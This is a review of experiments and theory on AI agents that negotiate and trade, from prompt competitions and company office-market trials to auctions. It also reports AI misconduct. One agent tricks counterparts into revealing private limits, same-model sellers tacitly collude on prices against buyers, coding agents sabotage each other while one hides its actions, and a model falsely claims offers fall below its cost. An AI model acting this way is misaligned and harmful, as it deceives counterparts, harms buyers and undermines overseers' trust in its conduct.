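To measure style, the researchers had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance. Warmth means friendliness, sympathy and an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance means assertiveness, competitive tactics and a focus on one's own interest. An agent can score high on both. One researcher independently rated some of the prompts as a check. The transcripts were consistent with the scores. Agents with warmer prompts thanked their counterparts much more often, and agents with more dominant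 prompts hedged less and asked more direct questions.

The researchers then fitted the equation

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × warmth + b₂ × dominance + error,

in which b₁ compares agents that are equally dominant but differ in warmth, and b₂ does the reverse. For the lease and the job, where the parties could trade one term against another, the results were as follows.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
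|---|---|---|
| Share of negotiations that ended in a deal | Higher | No clear effect |
| Own points, counting only deals | Lower | Higher |
| Both sides' points, counting only deals | No clear effect | Lower |
| Own points, counting failures as well | Higher | No clear effect |
| Counterpart's satisfaction | Higher | No clear effect |

Warm agents got worse terms in the deals they closed but earned more overall because they closed more deals. Suppose a warm agent closes 80 per cent of its negotiations and takes 45 per cent of the surplus in each deal, for an average of 36 per cent per negotiation. A tougher agent that closes only 60 per cent would have to take 60 per cent of the surplus in each deal to earn as much. When haggling over the chair, warm agents also closed more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied, but Vaccaro and colleagues claim higher earnings for them only in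 the negotiations with several terms.

The satisfaction scores came from the counterpart agents, which answered a questionnaire designed for people. When people negotiated with the agents and answered the same questions, their scores correlated moderately with the agents' scores (0.54). An agent's reported satisfaction is therefore a rough guide to how a person would feel.

### Why the ruthless agent lost

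One entrant named an agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to GlobeNewswire, the agent earned little because other agents routinely walked away without a deal.

The design of the competition probably contributed to this. The standard instructions included a reminder that every agent could walk away, and an agent without that reminder might have given in more often. Liu and colleagues' profit-trained buyer also lost some deals by bargaining hard, but most sellers stayed long enough for its lower prices to make up for the lost deals.

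An agent called "Therapist 2.0" did well by combining warmth with dominance. Its prompt told it to build rapport and listen, then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It had a selfish payoff preference and a friendly bargaining style. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that warmth and dominance strengthen or weaken each other's effects, so an agent with both should get the extra deals that go with warmth and the better terms that go with dominance.

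The overall winner, "NegoMate", analysed its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before each negotiation, and hid this analysis from its counterparts. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed.

Another agent claimed even more value by tricking its counterparts into revealing their private limits. It didn't win, because the ranking also counted counterparts' satisfaction, on which it scored in the bottom 4 per cent. It would have done better in a contest scored on profit alone. The popular summary of the competition, that warmth wins, therefore depends partly on the organisers' decision to include satisfaction in the score.

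The findings about warmth are also correlations across prompts that different people wrote. Someone who knows a lot about negotiation might write a prompt that is both warmer and more careful, and the equation's estimate of the effect of warmth would then include some of the benefit of care.

### Two models in one office market

*Project Deal* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether the model behind an agent matters. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents then traded the employees' belongings on the company's messaging platform, closing deals without asking the employees first. Each agent had a budget of $100.

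Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Employees actually exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

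| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals per person, Opus rather than Haiku | 2.07 more |
| Chance that an item sells, Opus rather than Haiku | 7 percentage points higher, possibly by chance |
| Price of the same item, Opus rather than Haiku as seller | $2.68 higher |
| Price of the same item, Opus rather than Haiku as buyer | $2.45 lower |
| Price from aggressive sellers, allowing for asking prices | No clear difference |
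| Price paid by aggressive buyers | No clear difference |

The two price effects add up to about $5 if one side switches from the weaker model to the stronger and the other side does the opposite. That is a lot in a market with a median price of $12. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken bicycle for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

The study's average prices overstate how much more Haiku buyers pay than Opus buyers, because the averages cover different goods. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of more than $5. The more reliable comparison, of identical items, suggests that a Haiku buyer overpays by about half that amount.

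Some participants asked for a friendly agent and others for one that would negotiate hard. Items from sellers who asked for hard negotiation sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that difference came from the higher asking prices those sellers had named in their interviews. The agents did follow instructions about tone. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy, and the agent stayed in character throughout the market. But tone is only one part of a bargaining style, and the agent's offers and concessions may have been much the same as those of other agents.

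People who had the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06. Among 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that favourable to Opus would happen by chance about one time in six.

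### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) is a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their taste in reading. Their agents then tried to swap the books for ones the employees would enjoy.

Each participant also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agent understood its owner. The agents put 61 per cent of the 45 possible pairs in the right order, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic found little wrong with how the agents traded, and the market's results fell short of the best possible mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners.

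Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The Swedish business site Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* gives some of the figures. There were 201 participants. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus made six times as much difference, or about 0.12.

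### Does toughness pay?

Kind agents did better in the competition and ruthless agents did better in Project Swap, but these results don't conflict, because the two experiments varied different things. In the competition, a warm prompt mostly changed how an agent spoke to its counterpart, and an agent like Therapist 2.0 could be warm and still want everything for itself. The cooperative instruction in Project Swap changed the agent's goal. An agent that cares whether others get a good book will sometimes accept a worse one, however it phrases its messages.

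The competition's results also match those of Swap on a narrower point. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, dominant agents got better terms than others and warm ones got worse terms. Tough agents in the competition did badly mainly when talks failed, and failure probably does less harm in an open market, where an agent that drives away one partner can approach another. In the competition, each pair negotiated only once, and both agents got nothing from that negotiation if they reached an impasse.

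Other differences are harder to assess. The competition used one small OpenAI model that was already old when the paper appeared in PNAS, and Swap used Claude models. The competition compared prompts by many writers, while Anthropic could change an instruction and run the same market again, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

Even so, a gain of 0.02 is very small, and Project Deal found no clear gain from aggressive instructions. Ruthlessness probably helps an agent a little when it can turn to other partners, but hurts it when an angry counterpart can end the only negotiation available.

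The gain may also depend on how many agents are ruthless. In Swap, half the agents were cooperative. If owners copied the ruthless instruction because it earned slightly more, ruthless agents would meet each other more often and might lose their advantage, as in the hawk–dove game. An advantage measured in an evenly split population therefore shows which way the mix would begin to move, but not where it would end.

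Owners would have a stronger reason to copy a successful agent's model than its instructions, and this copying could make bargaining more uniform. But they would need to know which model served them better, and the participants in Project Deal mostly couldn't tell. Companies that track thousands of purchases would presumably find out sooner.

### An agent that keeps notes

The agents in these markets took no lessons from one market to the next, but in *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) built an agent that does. In their simulation, six countries negotiate over tariffs and what share of each other's imports they supply. Each episode lasts five simulated years, with one round of negotiations a year. Language models might agree on a deal that a supplier lacks the capacity to fulfil, so the simulation carries out every valid agreement and calculates its effects. Each country's score, out of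 100, combines growth, inflation, unemployment, its trade balance and whether it met its import and export targets.

The agent, called TACTIC, runs on GPT-4o-mini, and its weights never change. It learns through what it writes down:

1. It records what it signed, with whom, and what the deal was worth after the goods arrived.
2. It updates a short profile of each counterpart, covering its trustworthiness, its predictability and how readily it concedes.
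3. It reflects on failures and writes a lesson for later, such as to ask for less, change the product or try another partner.
4. Before the next negotiation, it uses these notes to choose its main demand, the most it will concede and a fallback.

In the learning test, TACTIC controlled three countries for 20 episodes in a row, and an ordinary prompted agent with the same underlying model controlled the other three. TACTIC's average score rose from 58.2 in the first three episodes to 73.2 in the last three.

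Not all of this improvement came from learning. A version of TACTIC that lost its notes after every episode also improved, from 58.4 to 65.2. Neither it nor its opponent carried anything over between episodes, so its gain of 6.8 points must have another cause, such as easier conditions in later episodes or chance. Because all versions went through the same sequence of conditions, the gap of 8 points between the two versions at the end is a fair estimate of what the notes contributed. That is a little over half of the total rise, though the estimate is uncertain with only three random seeds.

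In Kong and colleagues' test, TACTIC adapted to a counterpart that could not adapt in return. The same was true of Chang's learner, whose opponents conceded based on elapsed time. TACTIC's score measures how well its own countries did, so it does not show whether TACTIC found better deals for both sides or got more out of its opponent. To look for convergence, researchers would have to let both sides learn.

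The simulation does show how a deal between two parties affects others. When a country promises one supplier a larger share of its imports, its other suppliers, which took no part in the negotiation, lose share in proportion to what they held. Suppose three suppliers have 20, 50 and 30 per cent of a market, and the first negotiates an increase to 30 per cent. The other two split the remaining 70 per cent 5 to 3, as before, and end up with 43.75 and 26.25 per cent.

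### What spreads when agents copy

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) study copying over several generations in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Their agents play the donor game, in which one agent can give up some of its resources so that another receives twice that amount. The donor can see how the recipient recently treated others. After each generation, the agents with the most resources survive, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This is close to the copying that the replicator equation describes, except that the new agents can revise what they copy.

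The same process of copying led to very different outcomes depending on the model. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became the most cooperative and earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o, all models from 2024. When agents could also pay to punish others, only the Claude societies used this option well. Results sometimes also differed between runs of the same model. Each society consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment didn't test what would happen if Claude and GPT-4o agents could read each other's strategies.

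Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied agents that learn from their own encounters in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. In each round, two agents choose a name from a list without communicating. They gain points if the names match and lose points otherwise. Each agent remembers only its own last few rounds and never sees the whole population, yet populations came to use a single name. Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference between them.

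The researchers then added a minority of agents that always used a different name. Once this minority was large enough, everyone else adopted that name. How large it had to be depended on the model and on how firmly the old name was established.

Neither experiment involves bargaining. In one, a donor decides alone how much to give, and the recipient can't make a demand. In the other, the naming game, both agents gain equally from any match, so neither has a reason to hold out for a particular name. This difference from bargaining matters especially for committed minorities, because the best reply to a stubborn bargainer is often to behave differently from it.

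We can see this in the demand game of Axtell and colleagues, where agents ask for 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a pie. Suppose everyone asks for 50, and then a fraction f of the population is replaced by agents that always ask for 70. A learner that goes on asking for 50 earns 50 × (1 − f) on average. If it asks for 30 instead, it always gets 30. It does better to give way when

50 × (1 − f) < 30, which means f > 2/5.

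If fewer than 40 per cent of agents are stubborn, they get nothing and the others ignore them. Above that level, learners start to ask for 30. The minority has influenced them, but the two groups' demands are now further apart. Once enough agents have given way, asking for 70 becomes worthwhile for other learners too, so the population may end up in the wasteful mix of 30s and 70s. The kind of minority that imposes a single name in the naming game could therefore split a bargaining population in two.

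De Jong and colleagues' fixed agents pulled learners towards their own number. Learners could meet that standard by copying it, but they can't meet a demand for 70 per cent by demanding 70 per cent themselves.

### Alike from the start or alike through learning?

Agents that run on the same model may bargain alike even before they interact with other agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents and reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. A Chinese account of the study, 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), reports that agents with the same base model varied little in their behaviour and made very similar choices at important points. This can hurt the agents themselves, because if they all judge the same option to be the best, they all choose it and get in each other's way.

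However, agents that share a model can still bargain differently. Every agent in the PNAS competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, but NegoMate reached a deal in four out of five negotiations, while some other agents drove most of their counterparts away. The competition's entrants had written long, deliberate prompts. In Project Deal, where the instructions came from an interview of less than ten minutes, the cowboy agent sounded different from the others, but asking agents to bargain hard or be friendly hardly affected prices.

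To find out whether agents grow alike through learning, researchers need to compare them with agents that can't remember past deals, not just measure how similar they are at the end. Suppose that agents on model A first demand 70 cents of a $1 surplus and agents on model B first demand 50 cents. After a thousand deals in a mixed market, the gap has fallen from 20 cents to 8. In a second market with the same goods and pairings, the agents lose their memories after every deal, and the gap falls only to 15 cents. Changing conditions, such as different goods or tighter deadlines, account for 5 of the 12 cents by which the gap shrank in the first market, and memory accounts for the other 7.

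Kong and colleagues made this kind of comparison for earnings when they erased the notes of one version of TACTIC. Memory also clearly contributed much to agreement in the naming game, since agents that began with different names ended with the same one. But the agents also shared a model, which may have made some names easier to settle on. In Vallinder and Hughes's societies, how much copying could achieve seems to have depended on the model. None of these experiments used two models in one population and measured the gap between their bargaining styles over time.

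### A shared style can hurt everyone else

Two sellers that bargain alike can benefit each other and harm their customers. According to 冷眸, agents in Anthropic's study came to collude on prices by watching public signals, without communicating directly. 一水 (2026) adds in another Chinese account, *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了*, that copies of the same model may begin to collude quickly.

A simple example shows why no secret message is needed. Two agents sell the same rice, which costs each of them $1 a bag, to buyers who would pay up to $2. They sell one bag a day between them and publish their prices. If both charge $1.90, each makes the sale every other day and earns 45 cents a day on average. An agent that cut its price to $1.89 would make every sale and earn 89 cents on the first day. If the other then cut its own price to cost, neither would earn anything afterwards. Holding the price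 at $1.90 is therefore better as long as

45 / (1 − δ) > 89,

where δ is the value today of a cent earned tomorrow. This is true whenever δ is above about 0.49, and a company that sells every day would normally value tomorrow's income far more than that.

Each seller must expect the other to answer a price cut with another cut. Copies of one model have good reason to expect this, because each would do the same. The sellers' behaviour is ordinary reciprocity, but it hurts the buyers. At $1.90, buyers keep 10 cents of each dollar of surplus, whereas competition between the sellers could have left them nearly all of it.

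An observer who looked only at the sellers would see stable prices, no conflict and nearly identical styles. So convergence isn't always good, and a test that counts only the negotiating agents' gains can't distinguish a good agreement from a cartel. Separate models might also collude, as presumably could those of Piche and colleagues' agents that learned to reciprocate. But collusion starts more easily in a market where most sellers use the same model.

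Agents that share a model do not always cooperate. 一水 describes another experiment in the study, in which three agents had to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, and only one could succeed. They tried to shut each other out instead of looking for a compromise, and Claude Opus 4.8 hid what it was doing. 冷眸 adds that stronger models were not necessarily better at settling such conflicts and could make them worse by acting faster. The sellers probably colluded because they could all earn more by keeping prices high, while the programming agents probably fought because they could not all finish their tasks.

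## How does hiding preferences and information change the outcome?

The two rice sellers could hold their price at $1.90 because each saw the other's price and could predict how the other would respond to a cut. Agents in a negotiation usually know much less about each other. A buyer may not know the seller's reservation price or payoff preference, such as whether the seller minds getting less than half. It may not know who the seller is, so it can't look up how the seller behaved in earlier deals. It also may not know the seller's policy, so it can't predict how the seller will respond to a bid.

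An agent can know one of these without knowing the others. For example, a buyer that knows the rice costs the seller $1 can't tell from that whether the seller would refuse $1.10 out of envy.

### Ten dollars and two kinds of responder

Suppose a selfish proposer has $10 to divide. A share p of responders are strict, meaning they have an envy weight of 1 in Fehr and Schmidt's model and refuse anything below about $3.33. The rest are lenient and accept any positive amount.

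A proposer that can see which kind it faces offers $3.33 to a strict responder and one cent to a lenient one. A proposer that can't see this has to make everyone the same offer. If it offers $3.33, it keeps $6.67 for certain. If it offers a cent, it keeps nearly the whole $10, but only when the responder is lenient, so it averages about 10 × (1 − p). The higher offer is better when

6.67 > 10 × (1 − p), which means p > ⅓.

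| | Visible types, 40% strict | Hidden types, 40% strict | Hidden types, 30% strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict responder earns | $3.33 | $3.33 | Nothing |
| Lenient responder earns | $0.01 | $3.33 | $0.01 |
| Proposer earns on average | $8.66 | $6.67 | $6.99 |
| Offers refused | None | None | 30% |

Hiding the responders' types costs the proposer about $2 in both populations. The populations differ by only ten percentage points in their share of strict responders, but that difference changes every offer. If there are enough strict responders, the lenient ones gain because the proposer can't tell them apart. If there are too few, the strict responders get nothing and 30 per cent of the surplus is lost.

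When responders have different preferences but the proposer can't see them, it makes them all the same offer. In the middle column they all accept, so someone who saw only the deals might think the responders had converged, although none of the agents has learned anything.

### Which preferences survive?

Agents act on their preferences, but if they copy the preferences of those that earn the most money, these earnings also determine which preferences spread. Theorists call this the indirect evolutionary approach.

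When proposers can see responders' types, strict, envious responders earn $3.33 and lenient ones earn a cent, so envy spreads. A responder with an envy weight of 2 would earn even more, $4. Envious responders never have to refuse an offer, because proposers adjust their offers to the preference they see.

When types are hidden, a responder's envy can't change the offer it receives and can only make the responder refuse money. With 40 per cent strict responders, both kinds earn the same as long as every proposer offers $3.33, but an occasional low offer leaves the strict ones earning slightly less. With 30 per cent, they earn one cent less per meeting. Envy therefore tends to disappear, though perhaps very slowly, as with the demanding responders in Gale and colleagues' model.

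*On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) compares known and hidden preferences in a broad class of games. According to the abstract of an earlier version, a selfish population can be unstable when agents interact in small groups and know each other's preferences. Agents that also care how their earnings compare with others' can then establish themselves. When preferences are hidden, selfishness is stable in a large set of environments, whatever mix of preferences the population starts with.

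The second result needs more than secrecy. A review that Weibull (2018) co-wrote finds that evolution favours pure self-interest only if preferences are private and the population is also large and well mixed, so that agents with a rare preference almost never meet each other. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, show what can happen when like meets like more often. The preference that survives is then partly moral, in the sense that an agent gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Such an agent maximises

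(1 − κ) × (its own payoff) + κ × (its payoff if the other side did the same),

where κ is between 0 and 1. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish.

The demand game over 10 units shows how this works. In the wasteful mix of agents demanding 4 and agents demanding 6, a newcomer that demands 5 earns only 3⅓, while the others earn 4. A selfish newcomer would therefore not demand 5. A moral one also considers that it would get 5 if its partner made the same demand, so it prefers 5 if

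(1 − κ) × 3⅓ + κ × 5 > 4,

or κ > 2/5. In a well-mixed population, this preference costs it two thirds of a unit per meeting. But if a fraction s of its meetings are with others like itself, it earns 3⅓ × (1 − s) + 5 × s, which is more than 4 when s is above 2/5. Its morality pays once it meets its own kind often enough, even though no agent can see another's preferences. This could happen among software agents if one firm ran many copies of its negotiator in the same market.

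### Rare glimpses and false signs

Preferences can also be partly hidden, so that agents only sometimes learn what a partner wants. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that even rare observation of a partner's preferences may destabilise a state in which every agent would lose by changing its behaviour alone, as summarised in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017).

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 helps explain why. Suppose everyone defects and earns 1. A few newcomers then arrive that cooperate only when they recognise a partner as another newcomer, which each does in 1% of its meetings with other newcomers. Ordinary defectors can't exploit them, because newcomers never cooperate with ordinary defectors. When two newcomers meet and only one recognises the other, they earn 0 and 5, an average of 2.5. The newcomers therefore earn slightly more than everyone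 else and spread.

This requires a reliable signal. Pardo shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, the old state remains stable no matter how often agents receive it. The newcomers would then cooperate with defectors nearly as often as with each other, and while they are rare, nearly all their partners are defectors.

Responders can also gain by faking a visible preference. A lenient responder that passes for a strict one earns $3.33 and never has to turn money down. If many do this, proposers have no reason to believe the signal, and preferences are in effect hidden again. A company can easily announce that its agent walks away from unfair offers, but the announcement is believable only if the agent has refused some.

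### A record of accepted offers

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, examined what such a record does to a population of imitators. In the simplest version of their model, an offer is either high or low, say $4 or $1 out of $10. Three styles matter:

- "Reasonable" agents offer $1 and accept $1.
- Generous but lenient agents offer $4 and would accept $1.
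- Fair agents offer $4 and refuse $1.

Each agent is equally likely to propose or respond. Without records, the population ends up consisting entirely of reasonable agents. When everyone offers $4, lenient and fair agents earn the same, because nobody offers them less. Their shares therefore drift at random, and once lenient responders are common enough, offering $1 earns more than offering $4.

If proposers sometimes learn that a responder has accepted a low offer, those who usually offer $4 may offer that responder less. If this lowers their average offer to lenient responders by $1, lenient agents earn less than fair ones, and fair agents replace them. If only fair and reasonable agents are left, the population becomes fair unless more than 70 per cent of it started out reasonable. Even a very small reduction in the offers would stop the drift.

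Nowak and colleagues also simulated 100 agents that could choose any offer and any threshold. In each generation an agent played about 50 rounds in each role, and agents with higher earnings had more offspring, which inherited their offers and thresholds with small random changes. Each accepted offer became known to a fraction w of the population. A proposer offered the smaller of its usual amount and the lowest amount it knew the responder had accepted, and occasionally tried a slightly lower offer. Offers and thresholds stayed close to zero when w was zero, and approached half of the sum as w rose.

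The final number depends on the assumption that no agent demands more as a responder than it keeps as a proposer. Without this restriction, a proposer with perfect knowledge of the threshold has to meet it, so the responder in effect makes the offer. Nowak and colleagues note that thresholds then climb until proposers hand over almost everything. The record gives responders an advantage, but the restriction limits their share to half.

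Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001) conclude in *Reward and punishment* that reputation can produce fairness in populations that learn or imitate, but that the chance to punish or reward is not enough without reputation. None of these agents cares about fairness. A responder refuses $1 because accepting it would cost more later, and a selfish agent that could plan ahead would do the same.

### Recognising a generous partner

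Being recognised is a greater risk for agents that give way. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained one central agent against a community of ten. The central agent played each batch of games with a randomly chosen partner, and both sides learned throughout. In each game, two agents divided peppers, cherries and strawberries, and neither knew what the items were worth to the other. Selfish agents received their own points as a reward, and prosocial agents received both sides' combined points. In half of the runs, the central agent saw a name tag for each partner.

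After training, the researchers tested the central agent against the prosocial members of its community. The table shows the scores of a selfish central agent when the two sides could communicate only through their offers. A score of 1 means the agent got every item it valued.

| Community and order of play | Without name tags | With name tags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prosocial partner in 10, moving first | 0.81 | 0.96 |
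| 1 prosocial partner in 10, moving second | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 5 prosocial partners in 10, moving first | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 5 prosocial partners in 10, moving second | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The tags let the agent connect a partner's behaviour in one game with its behaviour in the next, without disclosing the partner's preference. The agent's internal representations of its partners clustered by reward type, which it could only have worked out from how they bargained. Without tags, it had to make demands that would suit both selfish and prosocial partners, and the prosocial ones kept more.

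When the central agent was prosocial, tags made little difference. Its joint score with other prosocial agents rose by up to 0.04 in some settings and fell slightly in others. Cao and colleagues did not test the central agent against its selfish partners, so we don't know whether it also treated them differently once it could recognise them.

In Nowak and colleagues' model, the same kind of record benefits responders that refuse low offers, whereas here it harmed responders by revealing that they accept such offers.

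### Trades lost to private values

Hidden reservation prices can prevent profitable trades, because each side gains by exaggerating and the exaggerations sometimes block a deal. Suppose that a seller's cost and a buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between $1 and $2, and that each side knows only its own number. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rules of negotiation can then guarantee every profitable trade if both agents serve only their own profit, may walk away and get no outside subsidy.

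Under one rule, the buyer and seller each name a price at the same moment and trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. In the best equilibrium, a buyer with a value of $1.80 bids about $1.62, and a seller with a cost of $1.60 asks $1.65. They don't trade, though they could have shared a gain of 20 cents. Buyers and sellers trade only if the gain is at least 25 cents, so they lose about 16 per cent of the possible gains. No other rule does better on average under these conditions.

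The theorem applies only if the two ranges overlap, so that neither side can be sure a deal is possible. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' negotiations over rice, a fixed price of $2.10 would have been acceptable to both sides in every pair, so any failed deals came from the way the models bargained.

The theorem is also about selfish agents. A prosocial agent has no reason to hide its values from a partner with the same goal. Cao and colleagues let pairs of agents communicate only in symbols that had no meaning at the start. Two prosocial agents learned to use the symbols and reached 99 per cent of the best possible total, compared with 95 per cent without communication. One agent signalled what its items were worth, and the other worked out the division. A separate classifier identified 81 per cent of the signalling agent's item values from the messages, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.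 Two selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol and did no better than without communication.

Agents that shared a partner did not develop a common language. In the one mixed community where prosocial agents used the symbols successfully, five of them had the same partner, but each pair used the symbols differently.

### Ten language models, three levels of disclosure

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, found that selfish agents often trade worse when they know more about the other participants. The opposite might be expected if private information prevents deals. They put ten recent language models into three kinds of market and changed only what the prompt disclosed about the other participants. In the main experiments, each model dealt with copies of itself and was told to maximise its own gain.

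| Market | Least disclosure | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping units of two goods | Own values | Which good the other prefers | The other's exact values |
| Bargaining over one price | Own value or cost | Also that a profitable price exists | Both numbers |
| Auction with three buyers and three sellers | Own value or cost | The order of buyers by value and of sellers by cost | All the numbers |

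The next table compares outcomes under coarse and full disclosure. For trade and auctions, the numbers are percentages of the largest possible total gain. For bargaining, an equal split scores 1, an 80:20 split scores 0.64, and no deal scores 0.

| Model | Trade | Bargaining, up to six messages | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 to 90.8 | 0.71 to 0.83 | Lower |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 to 79.0 | Higher | Lower |
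| GPT-5.1 | 97.2 to 88.4 | 0.77 to 0.57 | 98.9 to 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 to 85.6 | Higher | 93.6 to 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lower | Higher | 94.6 to 64.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | Lower | 0.71 to 0.17 | 97.4 to 62.1 |

All the agents had the same objective, so these differences are in bargaining style. Full disclosure made some of them much easier to see. The three models with exact bargaining scores in the table differed by at most 0.06 under coarse disclosure and by up to 0.66 under full disclosure. Agents that seem to bargain alike may lack the information that would lead them to behave differently.

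### Exact values and smaller totals

A market built from the study's value pairs shows how exact values can reduce the total in trade. A has three units of X and one of Y, and B has one of X and three of Y. A values each unit of X at 45 and each unit of Y at 55, while B values them at 95 and 5.

If agent A gives agent B three X for three Y, A gains 30 and B gains 270, a total of 300. A would prefer to give only one X for the three Y. A would then gain 120 and B would gain 80, so the total would fall to 200. If A knows only that B prefers X, it can't tell whether B would accept this trade, but if it knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain.

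Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain while lowering both the other side's gain and the total. In markets where the second mover had more opportunity to make such counteroffers, full disclosure raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second mover's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the possible total, and the first mover's fell by 22.5. GPT-6 Luna also made more extractive counteroffers under full disclosure, but it still reached higher total gains because its proposals improved.

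Exact values were more useful when there were more goods to swap. With ten goods, nine of the ten models reached higher totals under full disclosure than under coarse disclosure, and GPT-6 Sol's total was nearly unchanged. GPT-5.1's total rose from 64 to 80 per cent. With two goods, knowing which one the other side prefers is enough to find the best swap, but with ten there are far more possible swaps.

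The effect of sharing exact values also depended on who received them. For four models, the researchers added a mediator, another copy of the same model instructed to maximise the total. It proposed one trade, which both sides could accept or refuse. The mediator did best with full information, when it came close to the maximum. In direct negotiation over the same markets, all four models did better under coarse disclosure. So exact values helped a model find a good trade, but led to worse results when the agents also used them to press for a larger share.

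### First offers and last offers

The shortest bargaining game is the ultimatum game, in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. Under full disclosure, GPT-5.1 played it much as textbook theory predicts. Sellers took 97.3 per cent of the surplus when they moved first and 0.4 per cent when they moved second. These responders behaved like the lenient ones in the $10 example. Under coarse disclosure, sellers that moved first took 68.8 per cent.

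Longer talks made the division more even for most models. With up to six messages, agreements between copies of Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.92 under full disclosure, up from 0.24 with two. Grok 4.7 was an exception, because although it reached a deal every time, sellers who moved first still took 98.7 per cent.

The two-message games also suggest that the informed side got a smaller share in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' negotiations partly because there was no final offer. When the seller made the offer, giving exact information only to the seller raised its gain in all ten models. The same information left the seller's gain unchanged or lower in nine of the ten when the buyer made the offer. An agent benefits most from knowing the other side's limit when it can make a demand just inside that limit.

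### Missed trades in the auction

In the auctions, each buyer submitted one bid and each seller one ask, without seeing anyone else's. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next-highest bid with the next-lowest ask, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. Full disclosure lowered total gains for nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gains fell from 97 to 78 per cent.

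The right buyers and sellers still met, and if every profitable pair had traded, all ten models would have reached more than 99 per cent of the possible gains. The loss came from the prices that buyers and sellers proposed. Under full disclosure, sellers in every model added larger markups to their costs, and buyers in nine models bid further below their values. Suppose an item is worth 80 to a buyer and costs a seller 30. A buyer that knows the cost may bid 40, and a seller that knows the value may ask 70. The bid is below the ask, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 50. The losses were largest where profit margins were wide.

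Full disclosure made the auction work like the demand game. When both sides know both numbers, any price between 30 and 80 can be an equilibrium, and each side prefers a different one. Agents that know only their own number are less sure how much they can demand, and the models here demanded less in that case. Private information can prevent trades, as Myerson and Satterthwaite showed, but it can also keep agents from fighting over a surplus whose size they don't know.

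### Different models in one negotiation

Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with each other. The table shows the percentage-point change from coarse to full disclosure for bargaining over a small or large surplus and for auctions with wide margins.

| Pair | Bargaining, small surplus | Bargaining, large surplus | Auction, wide margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 | +59.9 | −25.4 | −8.6 |
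| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | +38.1 | −13.3 | −17.9 |
| GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.3 | +7.7 | −28.4 | −16.5 |
| Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | +64.1 | +5.2 | −15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | +74.4 | +1.7 | −5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 | +77.7 | +8.8 | −10.2 |

When the surplus is small, few prices suit both sides, and agents easily miss them without exact numbers. In one negotiation with the least disclosure, the item cost a Claude seller 22.40 and was worth 26.60 to a GPT-5.1 buyer. The buyer offered 23.30, then 25, then 26. The seller falsely claimed each time that the offer was below its cost, and the two never reached a deal. With full disclosure, the buyer would have known that the claim was false.

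When the surplus was large, every pair that included GPT-5.1 did worse with full disclosure, as did GPT-5.1 when paired with its own copies. In the auctions, a model's results with its own copies predicted its results with other models less well. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only model that benefited from full disclosure among its own copies, but all three of its mixed pairs did worse overall with full disclosure.

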